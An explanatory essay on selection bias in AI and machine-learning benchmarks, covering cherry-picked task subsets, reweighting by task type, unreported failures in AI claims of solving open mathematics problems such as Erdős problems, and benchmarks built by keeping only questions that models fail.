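A biased benchmark can still measure progress correctly. If the new model had gained 5 points on every type of task, the benchmark would have shown a gain of 5, because the bias of 24 points would have been the same for both models. The benchmark misstates the difference between two models only if that difference varies from one type of task to another. It can also understate progress. If a model gained 2 points on recall and 10 on everything else, it would have improved by 8.4 points, but the benchmark would show a gain of only 3.6.

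The shares are the weak point of this calculation because people can disagree about how much of "knowing physics" is recall. An evaluator can avoid some of that disagreement by calculating the share at which the ranking changes. The old model scores higher than the rival only if recall makes up more than a third of the target range. Two people who put the share at 10% and 25% would therefore disagree about the scores but agree that the rival is better.

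### Keeping the best four results out of twenty

Cherry-picking tasks can make a method look better than an equally good one. Suppose a new method and an existing one are equally good on average, and a researcher runs both on 20 tasks. The difference between their scores on each task is an independent draw from a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 5 points. The researcher then reports only the four tasks on which the new method did best.

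The expected values of the four largest of 20 draws are 1.87, 1.41, 1.13 and 0.92 standard deviations above the mean. Their average is 1.33, so the expected lead is 1.33 × 5, or about 6.7 points. Four tasks chosen at random would show a lead of zero on average, with a standard error of 2.5 points. A reader who assumed the reported tasks were a random sample would see a lead of 2.7 standard errors and conclude that it was very unlikely to be due to luck.

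| Tasks run | Tasks reported | Expected lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Best 4 | 4.5 |
| 20 | Best 4 | 6.7 |
| 30 | Best 4 | 7.8 |
| 20 | Best 10 | 3.8 |
| 20 | All but the worst 4 | 1.7 |
| 20 | Any 4 at random | 0 |

Leaving out a few bad results distorts the comparison much less than reporting only a few good ones, but it still gives one of two equal methods a lead of 1.7 points. The leads are proportional to the standard deviation. They would be smaller if the tasks were closely related, because a method that did well on one would tend to do well on all of them, so the choice of tasks would matter less.

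Repeating the experiment on the same four tasks may not expose the problem. If the differences between tasks came from random noise, such as the random numbers used in training, the new method's lead would disappear in a second run. But if the new method really is better at those four tasks and worse at others, it will lead every time, and only testing on other tasks will show that the methods are equal overall.

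### Ranking the same methods on different tasks

Several studies have measured how much the choice of tasks affects how methods rank. They take methods already tested on a full collection of tasks and rank them again on many or all of its subsets.

*Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting* (Roque, Soares and colleagues, 2024) compared seven classical forecasting methods and six neural networks on 13 datasets, including sales, tourism, road traffic and the electrical-transformer data that Informer's developers collected. For each method, the team looked for the subsets of datasets on which it ranked highest. When four datasets were picked to favour each method, six of the 13 methods (46%) could come first and ten (77%) could finish in the top three. The team chose four because most studies in the field use about that many.

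| Datasets chosen | Methods that could come first | Methods that could reach the top three |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 54% | 92% |
| 4 | 46% | 77% |
| 6 | Not stated | 77% |

Using six datasets instead of three reduced the risk of wrongly naming a method the best by about 40%, according to Roque and colleagues. Informer could still come first on five datasets chosen to favour it, and a convolutional network called TCN could do so on six. On individual datasets, both ranked anywhere from first to last. The classical method ETS, which forecasts from a series' level, trend and seasonal pattern, ranked much more consistently and tied with a neural network called NHITS for the best median rank.

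These percentages describe what a determined cherry-picker could do. There are more than 700 ways to choose four datasets from this collection, and a method counts towards the 46% if it wins on just one of these sets. The chance that an honest researcher would pick such a set is much lower. The result is also partly good news for benchmarking, because the seven methods that never came first must be weaker on this collection. If all 13 had been equally good, nearly all of them could probably have come first on some set of four.

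Dehghani and colleagues did a similar analysis of SuperGLUE, a harder successor to GLUE with eight language tasks, using the scores of 55 models, mostly variants of the transformer. Across the 70 possible sets of four tasks, six different models came first, and there were nearly 60 different orderings of the top three. But in a closer comparison of ten architectures, two convolutional designs and one transformer variant never reached the top five on any of the task sets shown. They conclude that benchmark suites are quite good at filtering out poor architectures. Their results suggest that SuperGLUE could identify a group of strong models but not a single best one.

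They also re-ranked the efficient transformers that Long Range Arena was built to compare. BigBird had the best average over the five tasks in their analysis but did not rank first on any of them.

| Tasks counted | Best model |
|---|---|
| All five | BigBird |
| All except text classification | BigBird |
| All except document retrieval | BigBird |
| All except nested list operations | Sparse Transformer |
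| All except path tracing | Original transformer |
| Text classification only | Linear Transformer |
| Document retrieval only | Sparse Transformer |
| Nested list operations only | Reformer |
| Image classification only | Sparse Transformer |
| Path tracing only | Performer |

Without the path-tracing task, the original transformer would have ranked first, ahead of the efficient versions meant to improve on it. A developer with good reason to think path tracing irrelevant would therefore have drawn a different conclusion from the same experiments. Rankings exaggerate such changes, because a lead of a tenth of a point counts as much as a lead of ten points, so the margins matter as well as the order.

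The pattern also appears in image models. Dehghani and colleagues ranked 32 of them on the 19 tasks of the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark and found that 12 different models each came first on at least one task. On some tasks, the ranking was roughly the reverse of the ranking by overall score.

#### Choices that all look reasonable

A cherry-picker would have to invent a reason for choosing many of these subsets. Nießl, Herrmann and colleagues (2021), in *Over-optimism in benchmark studies and the multiplicity of design and analysis options*, therefore considered only choices that a careful researcher might make. They reanalysed a comparison of 13 methods for predicting how long cancer patients would survive, using 18 datasets of clinical and molecular measurements.

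The team had nine options for choosing datasets. They could use all 18, or only those above or below the median on one of four characteristics, such as the number of patients, which left eight to ten datasets. They combined these options with two performance measures, four ways to fill in results when a method failed to run, and four ways to combine scores across datasets. That made 9 × 2 × 4 × 4 = 288 versions of the same study.

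Eight of the 13 methods came first in at least one version, and four others came second in at least one. Ten came last or tied for last in at least one. Only Kaplan–Meier, which uses no information about the individual patient, never reached the top two, but it came third once.

An honest researcher would not try all 288 versions, so the team also simulated a researcher who changes one choice at a time and keeps whatever helps a favoured method. Eight of the 13 methods reached their best rank across all versions this way, and 11 needed no more than two changes. The choice of performance measure and datasets affected the rankings most, and the treatment of failed runs affected them least. Because task selection accounts for only part of the variation, a researcher could still favour a method to some extent even if the datasets were fixed.

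#### Small sets chosen without looking at results

A small set of tasks is not necessarily misleading. *Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter* (Gusev and Zaytsev, 2026) measured how well small sets chosen without looking at the models' results reproduce the ranking from a full benchmark. The paper used 112 datasets for classifying time series, 57 language tasks and 30 datasets for recommender systems. It compared rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones.

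Rankings on random sets of 2 to 20 datasets had an average correlation with the full ranking of about 0.92 for time series, 0.93 for language and 0.83 for recommender systems. Choosing datasets whose features differed as much as possible did better for time series and language. The best such method reached 0.95 with only five time-series datasets, though that figure is slightly inflated because it comes from the best of many combinations that Gusev and Zaytsev tried. For recommender systems, no method reliably beat random choice by this measure.

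Some random draws did worse than these averages. To be confident of a correlation of at least 0.90, a typical successful method needed 11 datasets for time series and 12 for language, and no method achieved this with 20 or fewer for recommender systems. Even with a correlation of 0.90, the top few places can be in the wrong order, as on SuperGLUE. Still, a few tasks chosen blindly usually give a fair picture of the whole ranking, whereas cherry-picking them after seeing the results can put a mediocre method first.

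### A bad idea that wins on twenty datasets

In *The UCR Time Series Archive*, Dau, Bagnall and colleagues (2018) used cherry-picking to make a deliberately bad method look good. They maintain a public archive of datasets for classifying time series, such as heartbeats or outlines of leaves. A standard baseline gives each new series the label of the closest training series by Euclidean distance.

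The team wrote a fictional report on a new distance measure called FQT, in which all the numbers came from real experiments. In a table of 20 datasets, FQT had a lower error rate than the baseline on every one, by 0.8 to 6.8 percentage points and by 2.7 on average. If the two measures were equally good and the datasets were a random sample, the chance of FQT winning on all 20 would be about one in a million.

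First quarter truncation (FQT) deletes the first 25% of every series and then calculates the ordinary distance. The archive held 85 datasets at the time of the experiment. FQT won on 19 of them, meaning it lowered the error rate by at least one percentage point, and lost or drew on the other 66. The losses were generally larger than the wins. On a dataset of medical images, FQT raised the error rate by 23 points.

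Dau and colleagues admit that a reader would have been suspicious of such a crude method. They are concerned about methods that, like this one, do a little better on a few datasets and much worse on most, but come with an impressive explanation. They cite published papers that report results on 22 or 48 of the archive's datasets without explaining the choice, but make clear that they are not accusing anyone.

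A table of wins on selected datasets doesn't show how large the losses are on the others. A scatter plot of the whole archive, with one point per dataset, takes little space and would have made FQT's failures obvious.

### Win rates across a whole field

Readers usually can't rerun a study on tasks it left out, but they can look for patterns across many studies. *A Plea for Neutral Comparison Studies in Computational Sciences* reports a survey of papers that introduced new methods. These papers often described the new method as better than existing ones in some respect, and never as worse. As one explanation, *A Plea* suggests that researchers sometimes search for a dataset on which their method performs best.

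Ebiele, Bendechache and Brennan (2026), in *Bias in Filter Feature Selection Evaluation*, looked for signs of this in research on feature selection (choosing which of a dataset's variables a model should use). They examined 28 studies from 1994 to 2025 and calculated each study's win rate, the percentage of its reported datasets on which the new method beat every baseline.

| Period | Average number of datasets | Average number of baselines | Average win rate |
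|---|---|---|---|
| 1990s and 2000s | 3.4 | 2.6 | 100% |
| 2010s | 6.9 | 2.9 | 75.7% |
| 2020s | 11.0 | 7.7 | 68.5% |
| All studies | 7.8 | 4.6 | 78.0% |

Studies that used fewer datasets reported higher win rates. The win rate averaged 87% in the ten studies that used four datasets or fewer, and 70% in the eight that used ten or more and for which a win rate was available. In a regression, the numbers of datasets, baselines and new methods together accounted for 33% of the variation in win rates.

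If the new methods and the baselines had all been equally good, the new ones would have come first on about 31% of datasets, given how many of each the studies included. The observed rate of 78% is far higher, but new methods ought to beat old ones, because researchers build on earlier work and seldom publish a method that fails. The decline over time also has explanations other than selection bias. A new method has to beat every baseline to come first, so adding baselines lowers the rate. Improvement is also harder in a mature field, as Ebiele and colleagues acknowledge.

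The sample adds further uncertainty, because Ebiele and colleagues chose the studies by hand and, where a study reported several set-ups, recorded the one with the most wins. Their results are consistent with biased selection of datasets, but honest researchers could produce much the same numbers if successes were much more likely to be published.

One of their examples shows more directly how much a missing dataset can matter. A 2024 study tested a new method on eight datasets, and the method's accuracy averaged 83.95%. The hardest dataset was nci9, a cancer dataset with nine classes, on which the method reached only 58.33%. Leaving out nci9 would have raised the average by 3.66 percentage points, and leaving out the three hardest datasets would have raised it by 8.66. The study reported all eight results, but only four of the 28 studies used nci9 at all.

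### What recomputing a ranking cannot show

None of these analyses proves that anyone picked tasks to get a better result. Roque and colleagues found that a researcher could make Informer look like the best of 13 methods, not that anyone had. Dau and colleagues say that an outsider can hardly ever tell whether a subset was chosen fairly before the results were known. Nießl and colleagues make the same point about every choice in a study's design.

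From about 2006 to 2011, people who wanted to use the UCR archive had to promise informally to test on all of its datasets, but some then reported results on only a few. This is circumstantial evidence of cherry-picking, though there are also good reasons to use a subset. Dau and colleagues praise one team that tested on 17 datasets and explained that it had picked small ones because its algorithm was slow.

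If results on the whole collection are available, an evaluator can at least check how unusual the reported subset is. Twenty tasks allow 4,845 different sets of four. If the reported set gives the new method a larger lead than nearly all the others, chance is a poor explanation, and the authors should be able to offer a better one. For instance, the method may have been designed for long series and tested on the four longest, in which case the claim should be about long series.

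Recomputing a ranking also can't make up for kinds of task that the collection lacks. Every subset of SuperGLUE, for example, consists of language tasks. The ranking on a full collection is therefore only a reference point. Roque and colleagues measured how far the ranking on a chosen subset departs from the ranking on all 13 of their datasets, but those datasets are themselves a selection of what people forecast.

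### Reweighting the results by type of task

If a benchmark has the wrong mix of tasks, an evaluator can correct the score without running any new tests. The method is to calculate the average score for each type of task and then weight it by that type's share of the target range:

corrected score = W₁ × (average on type 1) + W₂ × (average on type 2) + …

In the recall example, the weights are 0.2 for recall tasks and 0.8 for other tasks, so the corrected score is 0.2 × 70 + 0.8 × 30 = 38, the true average. Statisticians get the same answer by weighting each task by one divided by its probability of selection. Each recall task counts as 1/0.4 = 2.5 tasks, and each of the other tasks counts as 1/0.025 = 40. The 80 recall tasks therefore represent 200 tasks and the 20 other tasks represent 800, which add up to the 1,000 tasks in the target range.

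Taking an ordinary average is also a choice of weights, though often an accidental one. Dehghani and colleagues cite the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark, where two of the 19 tasks use the same computer-generated pictures of simple shapes, so these pictures count twice in the overall score. Averaging within each group of related tasks first, and then across the groups, would prevent this.

Correcting the mix makes the score less precise. In the recall example, 20 tasks carry 80% of the weight, so a few lucky answers on them can move the result considerably. If scores vary equally within each type of task, the 100 tasks give about as precise an estimate as 31 tasks drawn in the right proportions.

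The correction also depends on two conditions, which *Gradient-Boosted Pseudo-Weighting* (2025) states for surveys of volunteers. Whether people take part must be unrelated to how they answer, among those with the same known characteristics, and everyone in the population must have some chance of taking part.

For a benchmark, the first condition means that within each type, the choice of tasks must have nothing to do with how well the model does on them. Suppose the benchmark's makers had picked 20 easy tasks of the other type, so that the model scored 50 on them but would score 30 on that type as a whole. The raw benchmark score would be 66. The corrected score would be 54, which is still 16 points too high.

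Surveys provide examples of both outcomes. *Nonresponse Bias* (National Research Council, 2013) describes a survey on adult education that women were more likely to answer than men, and weighting by sex solved the problem. The report also describes a US time-use survey that overestimated volunteering because volunteers are more willing to answer surveys. That was true within demographic groups as well as between them, so weighting by group could not remove the bias. Benchmark types such as "calculation" or "reading comprehension" are broad enough for the same problem to occur within them.

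The second condition fails if a type of task is absent. Its probability of selection is zero, and there is no result to give a larger weight. Suppose that the target range is 20% recall, 50% calculation and 30% finding errors, and that the model scores 70 on recall and 30 on calculation. The benchmark contains no error-finding tasks. All the evaluator can calculate is

0.2 × 70 + 0.5 × 30 + 0.3 × (unknown score) = 29 + 0.3 × (unknown score)

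The true average could be anywhere from 29, if the model never finds an error, to 59, if it always does. An evaluator who ignores the missing type and rescales the other weights gets 29 / 0.7, or about 41, which assumes that the model is as good at finding errors as it is, on average, at recall and calculation. Adding more recall and calculation tasks would not narrow the 29-to-59 range, but even a small sample of error-finding tasks would. If the model found 10 errors out of 20, for example, the estimate would be 44, with a standard error of about 3 points from the error-finding tasks.

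## Counting attempts as well as successes: open problems in mathematics

Open problems are attractive tests for AI models because there is no published solution for a model to have memorised, and mathematicians agree that solving a good one is an achievement. AI systems solved a great many in 2026. On November 20, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with the company's internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics. In the LessWrong post *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, the pseudonymous djbinder (2026) could find no precedent in the history of science for the months before the proof.

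A list of solved problems is still an extremely selective sample, because it leaves out every problem that was tried but not solved. A researcher who reports the best four of twenty results has at least obtained twenty results, but readers of an announcement about open problems often don't know whether the model tried twenty problems or two thousand, or who chose them. Sceptics could therefore suspect that AI companies had found the problems that suited their models and left the rest unreported.

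### Successes without failures

Early in 2026, after GPT-5.2 Pro helped solve a number theory problem posed by Paul Erdős, the mathematician Terence Tao called the result "perhaps the most unambiguous instance" of an AI solving an open problem. But he also warned that people rarely publish negative results while positive ones go viral, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem*. A database of AI attempts on Erdős problems, compiled by Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven, showed success rates of only 1% to 2%, with the successes clustered among the easier problems. Those figures describe the models of January 2026 and are now well out of date.

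Tao returned to reporting bias in his lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, quotes his summary: "Successes are announced and failures are not." He listed three other weaknesses in the evidence: developers often don't disclose how many attempts they made or what these cost, outsiders can't tell how much human mathematicians guided the model, and much of a solution may already exist in the literature. Adamczewski and Bloom add that nobody had systematically compared different models on the same problems.

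Leaving out the failures also makes solutions look cheap. On August 1, OpenAI announced ten results from an internal version of its Astra model, at less than $2,000 each. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) pointed out that there was no news on how many other problems had cost $2,000 without yielding a solution. If failed attempts cost the same as successful ones, then

cost per solution = cost per attempt / success rate

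Ten solutions would have cost up to $4,000 each if 20 problems had been attempted, and up to $200,000 each if 1,000 had.

Even the number of successes can be uncertain. On Christmas Day 2025, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price announced that GPT-5.2 had solved Erdős problem 333. A few hours later, someone noticed that Erdős had settled it himself in a 1977 paper. A team led by Google DeepMind ran its Gemini model on 700 conjectures and reported four new solutions, along with forgotten solutions to nine more problems. Finding lost papers is useful, but counting those nine as successes would more than triple Gemini's apparent success rate.

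In May 2026 another DeepMind team reported that its agent had resolved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems. Adamczewski and Bloom found that the nine were formal statements belonging to seven problems, and that the agent had unambiguously resolved four of the seven. For one of the other three, it had proved only a variant.

OpenAI disclosed more in October, when it released 722 papers on 372 problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* promised statistics on the number of problems attempted, which the company put at about 4,000. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% of the 372 results were full solutions and another 27% settled special cases. That makes about 234 full solutions, or 6% of the problems attempted.

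The average result took the equivalent of three hours of computing on ChatGPT Pro. But one of the most striking, a proof that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8, did not come from OpenAI's standard procedure, so it isn't evidence of what three hours of computing can achieve.

Disclosing the number of attempts removes reporting bias but not task selection bias, because OpenAI chose which 4,000 problems to try. Counting all open problems instead would make no sense. As Tao (2026) observed in September, anyone can generate open problems at will, such as finding the 10^10^10th digit of π, and most of them are too easy, too hard or too isolated to be instructive. Adding enough of these problems to the list could push any model's success rate towards zero. Leech and colleagues note that OpenAI's rate in October was below the 45% it announced earlier, but that would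 indicate a decline only if the two sets of problems were equally hard.

### Why Erdős problems suited AI

Erdős posed problems throughout his career and often offered cash prizes for solutions. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, began collecting the problems on a website in 2023. By August 2026 the site listed 1,217, of which 652 were open.

According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, the Erdős problems became a testing ground mainly because most belong to number theory, combinatorics and graph theory, where language models have done better than in other areas. The problems also vary widely in difficulty, so even a fairly weak model could solve some. Jared Duker Lichtman of Stanford told the magazine that AI companies realised a single public list "could effectively be a benchmark".

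Many of the problems are also short. The Erdős–Straus conjecture, for instance, is that for every whole number n above 2 there are three different positive whole numbers x, y and z with

4/n = 1/x + 1/y + 1/z

For n = 5, the numbers 2, 4 and 20 work. A statement like this is easy to write in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check proofs. Computer checking matters because many of the people using AI on Erdős problems cannot check the output themselves. Price says he lacks the mathematics to verify the solutions he gets. Bloom complained to Quanta about 100- to 200-page papers that an AI has written and checked and that no human will ever read.

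Bloom has also criticised the use of his list as a benchmark. He and Adamczewski write that many of the problems AI solved were obscure, and that mathematicians had forgotten them until the website made them popular. The solutions were straightforward modifications of well-known techniques. A problem that has been open for fifty years isn't necessarily hard, since perhaps nobody spent more than an afternoon on it.

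This explanation fits last winter's results much better than later ones. In May, an internal OpenAI model disproved Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Mathematicians had written many papers about the problem and generally believed the conjecture. The model found a counterexample using algebraic number theory, a distant field that nobody had successfully applied to the question. Tim Gowers, a Fields medallist, wrote that he would have recommended the paper to a leading journal without hesitation. Bloom describes two other problems that AI solved, numbers 146 and 183, as famous in their fields.

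The number of Erdős problems that AI solves is a poor guide to its progress relative to people, because some people have quit working on them. Noga Alon of Princeton, who has solved a few dozen, told Quanta that he had stopped trying because there was no longer any point. If others do the same, AI's share of new solutions will rise even if the models stop improving.

### The same 68 problems for every model

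The research organisation Epoch AI set out to measure success on a fixed list of problems. Bloom chose 68 conjectures from the 652 open problems, looking for the most interesting and apparently most difficult. He included a problem only if a human's solution to it would merit a paper in a high-level journal, and he set no upper limit on difficulty. He avoided problems where solving one would immediately solve another, except for three conjectures about whether five, six or seven colours are needed to colour the plane so that no two points one unit apart have the same colour.

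Bloom calls his choice of problems "very personal and subjective" and admits that it leans towards his own interests. Seven of the problems concern Sidon sets, which are sets of numbers whose pairwise sums are all different. But he chose the problems for their mathematical importance, before Epoch ran the models. The selection may still favour or penalise AI, but not because anyone removed the problems that the models failed to solve.

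A model scored a point only by proving or disproving the conjecture in Lean. Earlier benchmarks of open problems, HorizonMath and FrontierMath: Open Problems, instead ask for an object that a program can check, such as a graph or an algorithm. This requirement excludes most research mathematics, which calls for proofs of general statements. It can also leave a model searching for something that doesn't exist. FrontierMath: Open Problems estimates that 10% to 40% of its problems have no solution of the required kind. In Lean, a false conjecture is still a fair task because the model can prove that it is false.

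Each model could try each problem once, spending at most $300 and 72 hours on it. The models worked without human guidance or internet access, but had mathematical software and an offline collection of 476,000 papers.

| Model | Solved | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (pre-release) | 2 of 68 | 3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 of 68 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 of 68 | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0 of 68 | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 of 68 | 0% |

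Astra's two solutions cost $218 and $247. If Epoch had published only these successes, readers would have concluded that Astra could solve an important Erdős problem for under $250. Counting the 66 failures, Adamczewski and Bloom estimate the expected cost of a solution at roughly $10,000, about forty times as much. They still think this may be a modest price for solving an important open problem.

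Two successes out of 68 are consistent with a true rate from about 0.4% to 10%, so on these scores alone Astra's lead over the other models could be luck, but further attempts suggest that it wasn't. Epoch ran the same version of Astra again with larger budgets and different set-ups. Over all its attempts, Astra solved one of the two problems six times out of six and the other four times out of four. Each of the ten solutions cost less than $300. The other four models had each failed on both problems.

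The extra attempts also produced solutions to three more problems, at a total cost of over $220,000 for the five. One of them, dating from 1931, is to find how small the largest member of a set of n whole numbers can be if no two subsets have the same sum. Powers of two have this property (1, 2, 4 and 8 give every total from 1 to 15 exactly once), and their largest member is 2ⁿ⁻¹. Erdős conjectured that the largest member could not be smaller than this by more than some fixed factor. Astra proved that it can be smaller by any factor, given a suitable set. Astra had also solved this problem in the original run, but Epoch didn't count it because the attempt cost $405, which was over the budget. Epoch had based the budget on a cheaper model's prices because Astra's were not yet public.

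The scores probably understate what the models can do in mathematics, because a model that finds a proof scores nothing unless it also translates the proof into Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that the AI proof about unit distances was 18 pages long, but the Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to derive a deep result that Lean's standard library lacked.

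Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the web page that tracks the benchmark's 68 problems, recorded 17 of them as solved by October 29, many through OpenAI's October release. So a quarter of the problems, which an expert had chosen for their difficulty, were solved within about two months. Astra's 3% was an accurate result for one model on one budget, but it was a poor guide to how many of the problems would still be open by November.

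### Starting from the most-discussed problems

djbinder approached the selection question from the other end, ranking open problems by how often papers mention them and then checking which had fallen. Of the 100 most-discussed, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months. That is more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when the best single year had four.

Ranking by mentions makes it much harder for AI's strengths to influence the list. Mathematicians wrote most of those papers before any model could do research, and they mentioned a problem because it mattered to their work. Nobody made the problems by working back from answers that a model could produce, as happened with symbolic integration. The method also deals with unreported failures, because an open problem counts as unsolved whether ten companies have secretly failed at it or none has tried.

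Some bias may remain. Papers mention a problem more often if it has a standard name and belongs to a large field, so important questions in small fields will rank too low. A much-discussed problem also has a large literature of partial results and techniques that language models are trained on, which could make it easier for AI than an equally deep problem that few people have written about. AI companies also have a strong incentive to spend the most on famous problems, so the share solved among the top 100 is probably higher than it would be among equally difficult problems that bring less publicity.

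Including recent papers in the count could also bias the ranking, because a solution attracts citations, which could lift a newly solved problem into the top 100 and push an unsolved one out. Freezing the ranking at a date before the wave of AI results would prevent this. None of these biases seems large enough to explain 32 solutions in half a year when the previous record was four in a full year.

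The figure is lower but still substantial under ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026), which ranks problems by having language models compare them in pairs and judge which is more important. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI's October release included proofs for 90 of the 500, or 18%. Mentions are the better basis for ranking here, because the models that judge importance could have the same blind spots as the models that solve the problems.

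djbinder also tested a more specific version of the sceptics' charge, that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples. This was plausible, because a counterexample can be a single object that a computer finds by searching and then checks. The unit distance result was one, and so was Alpöge's disproof in July of the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions, which he said Claude Fable 5 had discovered. Yet among the 300 most-discussed problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. Leech and colleagues found almost the same share, 78 out of 372, in OpenAI's release. If AI systems do have a favourite type of problem, it isn't this one.

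### Success per attempt and share of problems solved

These studies seem to disagree about how good AI is at open problems because they measure different things. Epoch's run measures how often an attempt succeeds when one model works on a given list of problems with a given budget. djbinder's count measures the share of important problems that anyone has solved, however many attempts it took.

| Problems | Who tried | Fully solved | Share |
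|---|---|---|---|
| 700 conjectures from Bloom's site | Gemini, by January 2026 | 4 | 0.6% |
| Bloom's 68 chosen conjectures | GPT-6 Astra, one attempt each | 2 | 3% |
| About 4,000 chosen by OpenAI | OpenAI's internal model | About 234 | 6% |
| Bloom's 68 chosen conjectures | Anyone, by October 29 | 17 | 25% |
| The 100 most-discussed problems | Anyone, in six months | 32 | 32% |

The link between the two measures depends on how the chances of success vary between problems. If an attempt on problem i succeeds with probability pᵢ, and people make nᵢ independent attempts on it, then

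expected share solved = average of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)^nᵢ

If a model had a 3% chance of solving each problem on every attempt, twenty attempts at each would solve about 46% of them. A model that always solved the same 3% of the problems and never solved the others would still solve only 3% after twenty attempts at each.

Epoch's repeated runs look more like the second case. Astra solved two problems on every attempt, failed on every attempt at 56 others (two to five attempts each), and solved three on some attempts but not others. The 3% therefore mostly reflects how many of the problems Astra could solve, and running the same model again on the same budget would probably add little. Larger budgets helped somewhat, and the October release suggests that a stronger model helps far more.

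A mathematician deciding whether to spend $300 on a problem needs the success rate per attempt, preferably for the current model on similar problems. A funding agency trying to predict which questions will still be open in two years needs the share solved and how quickly it is rising. Neither figure can replace the other, because a company that solves 32 famous problems may have failed at thousands, and a model that fails 97% of the time may still solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

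## What goes wrong when tasks are chosen because models fail them

An evaluator who worries that a test overstates a model's ability can overcorrect by keeping only the tasks that current models fail. This leaves plenty of room for improvement, but the scores are still biased, usually downwards. The covariance in the bias formula is negative because a task's chance of selection falls as the model's score on it rises.

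In *adversarial filtering*, the benchmark's makers run a model, called the adversary, on a pool of questions and delete those it answers correctly. Other makers ask people to write questions while a model answers them, and keep only those the model gets wrong. A looser method is to design whole tasks around something models seem to be bad at, without checking each task against a model.

### Two equally good models

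Suppose a pool has 1,000 questions and models A and B each solve 600 of them, with independent errors. The benchmark's makers delete the 600 that A solves. On the 400 that remain, A scores 0%, while B solves 240 and still scores 60%. If the makers had instead deleted the questions B solves, B would have scored 0% and A 60%.

Real models train on similar text and tend to fail the same questions, which shrinks the gap. If ρ is the correlation between A's results and B's across the pool, then

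B's score on the filtered test = 60% × (1 − ρ)

With a correlation of 0.8, B scores 12%. The test is then less unfair to A, but it understates B's ability far more.

The filter also exaggerates later progress. The table adds a successor to A that solves 700 of the original 1,000 questions.

| Correlation with A's results | B (60% of the pool) | A's successor (70% of the pool) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 70% |
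| 0.5 | 30% | 42% |
| 0.8 | 12% | 25% |

With a correlation of 0.5, the successor solves 168 of the questions that A failed and fails 68 that A solved. Its real gain is 100 questions, or 10 percentage points. But the filtered test contains only the questions that A failed, so the score rises from 0% to 42%.

Even A would score higher if someone ran it again, because language models usually pick their words partly at random. Suppose A always solves 500 of the questions, always fails 300, and has an even chance on each of the other 200. After one run, the filter keeps about 400 questions, and A has an even chance on about 100 of them. A second run would therefore score about 12.5%, and progress should be measured from that score rather than from zero.

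### Changing the adversary

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, tested how much it matters which model serves as the adversary, the model used to filter a dataset. They filtered four language datasets with each of 18 transformer models in turn, then ran all 18 on each filtered version. The filter trained many simple classifiers on the adversary's internal representations of the questions, deleted the questions that enough classifiers got right, and repeated this until few questions qualified for deletion.

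In one of the datasets, MNLI, a model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full set. When the strongest model served as the adversary, no model scored above 45% on the remaining examples. Random guessing would score about 33%.

Nearly every model dropped several places in the ranking when the team filtered the questions with a copy of the same pretrained model, and none rose. This is the same unfairness as in the two-model example, but weaker because the models' errors are correlated. The order of the other models also changed from one adversary to the next. Some of that was probably noise, as Phang and colleagues acknowledge. With the strongest adversaries, all the MNLI scores fell within a range of about ten points, so a few questions could move a model several places.

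They found similar signs in ANLI, a dataset of questions people wrote to fool a particular model. In the two rounds that targeted RoBERTa-Large, most models did about as well as guessing, but RoBERTa-Large did markedly worse. This evidence is weaker because only two of the 18 models had been targets.

Filtering also raised the share of questions with doubtful answers. Five people had labelled each MNLI question, and the stronger the adversary, the less they agreed on the questions that remained. Suppose that 30 of 1,000 questions have a wrong answer in the key. A model that answers those 30 correctly will be marked wrong on all of them. If it is marked wrong on 100 questions in total and the filtered test keeps only those, the share of questions with a wrong key grows from 3% to 30%, and a perfect model would score 70%.

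Phang and colleagues suggest that combining several adversaries might spread the disadvantage more evenly, though it would not remove the doubtful questions. New models would also still have an advantage. If the makers keep every question that A or B fails, 640 questions remain and each model scores 37.5%. If they keep only the questions that both fail, 160 remain and each scores 0%. A third model of equal ability, with independent errors, would score 60% on either test.

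The models in this study are very small by today's standards, with at most 1.5 billion parameters, so the effects may be larger or smaller in current models. But the arithmetic behind the effects applies to models of any size.

### How people misread low scores

Samuel Bowman, who also worked on the filtering study, described the opposite of hype in *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (Bowman, 2021). *Underclaiming* means implying that the best systems are less capable than they are. Bowman pointed out that if a model makes any mistakes, someone can collect them into a test on which it scores zero. Many questions about language call for judgement, so even a careful person will sometimes disagree with the majority, and would also score 0% on a test made of the questions where they disagreed. Bowman concluded that absolute scores on such tests are "meaningless as measures of model capabilities".

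Researchers have drawn broad conclusions from results on tasks chosen because models fail them. Talmor and colleagues (2020), for example, cited the ANLI results as evidence that language models ignore negation. Papers also kept citing low scores after models had improved. In 2017 Jia and Liang showed that small automatic changes to a reading test cut a leading system's score from 81 to 39. By 2019 a newer model scored 69 on the same altered questions, yet an award-winning 2020 paper still used the old result to support a claim about "current deep learning systems".

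Bowman is right that low scores are "meaningless" for the adversary and its close relatives, but high scores are still informative. A later model that solved 390 of the 400 questions A had failed would very probably also solve nearly all of the easier 600.

#### Humanity's Last Exam

*Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) is the best-known recent benchmark built from questions that models fail. It has 2,500 expert-level questions from dozens of academic subjects. The organisers tested each question on leading language models and rejected it if the models answered correctly.

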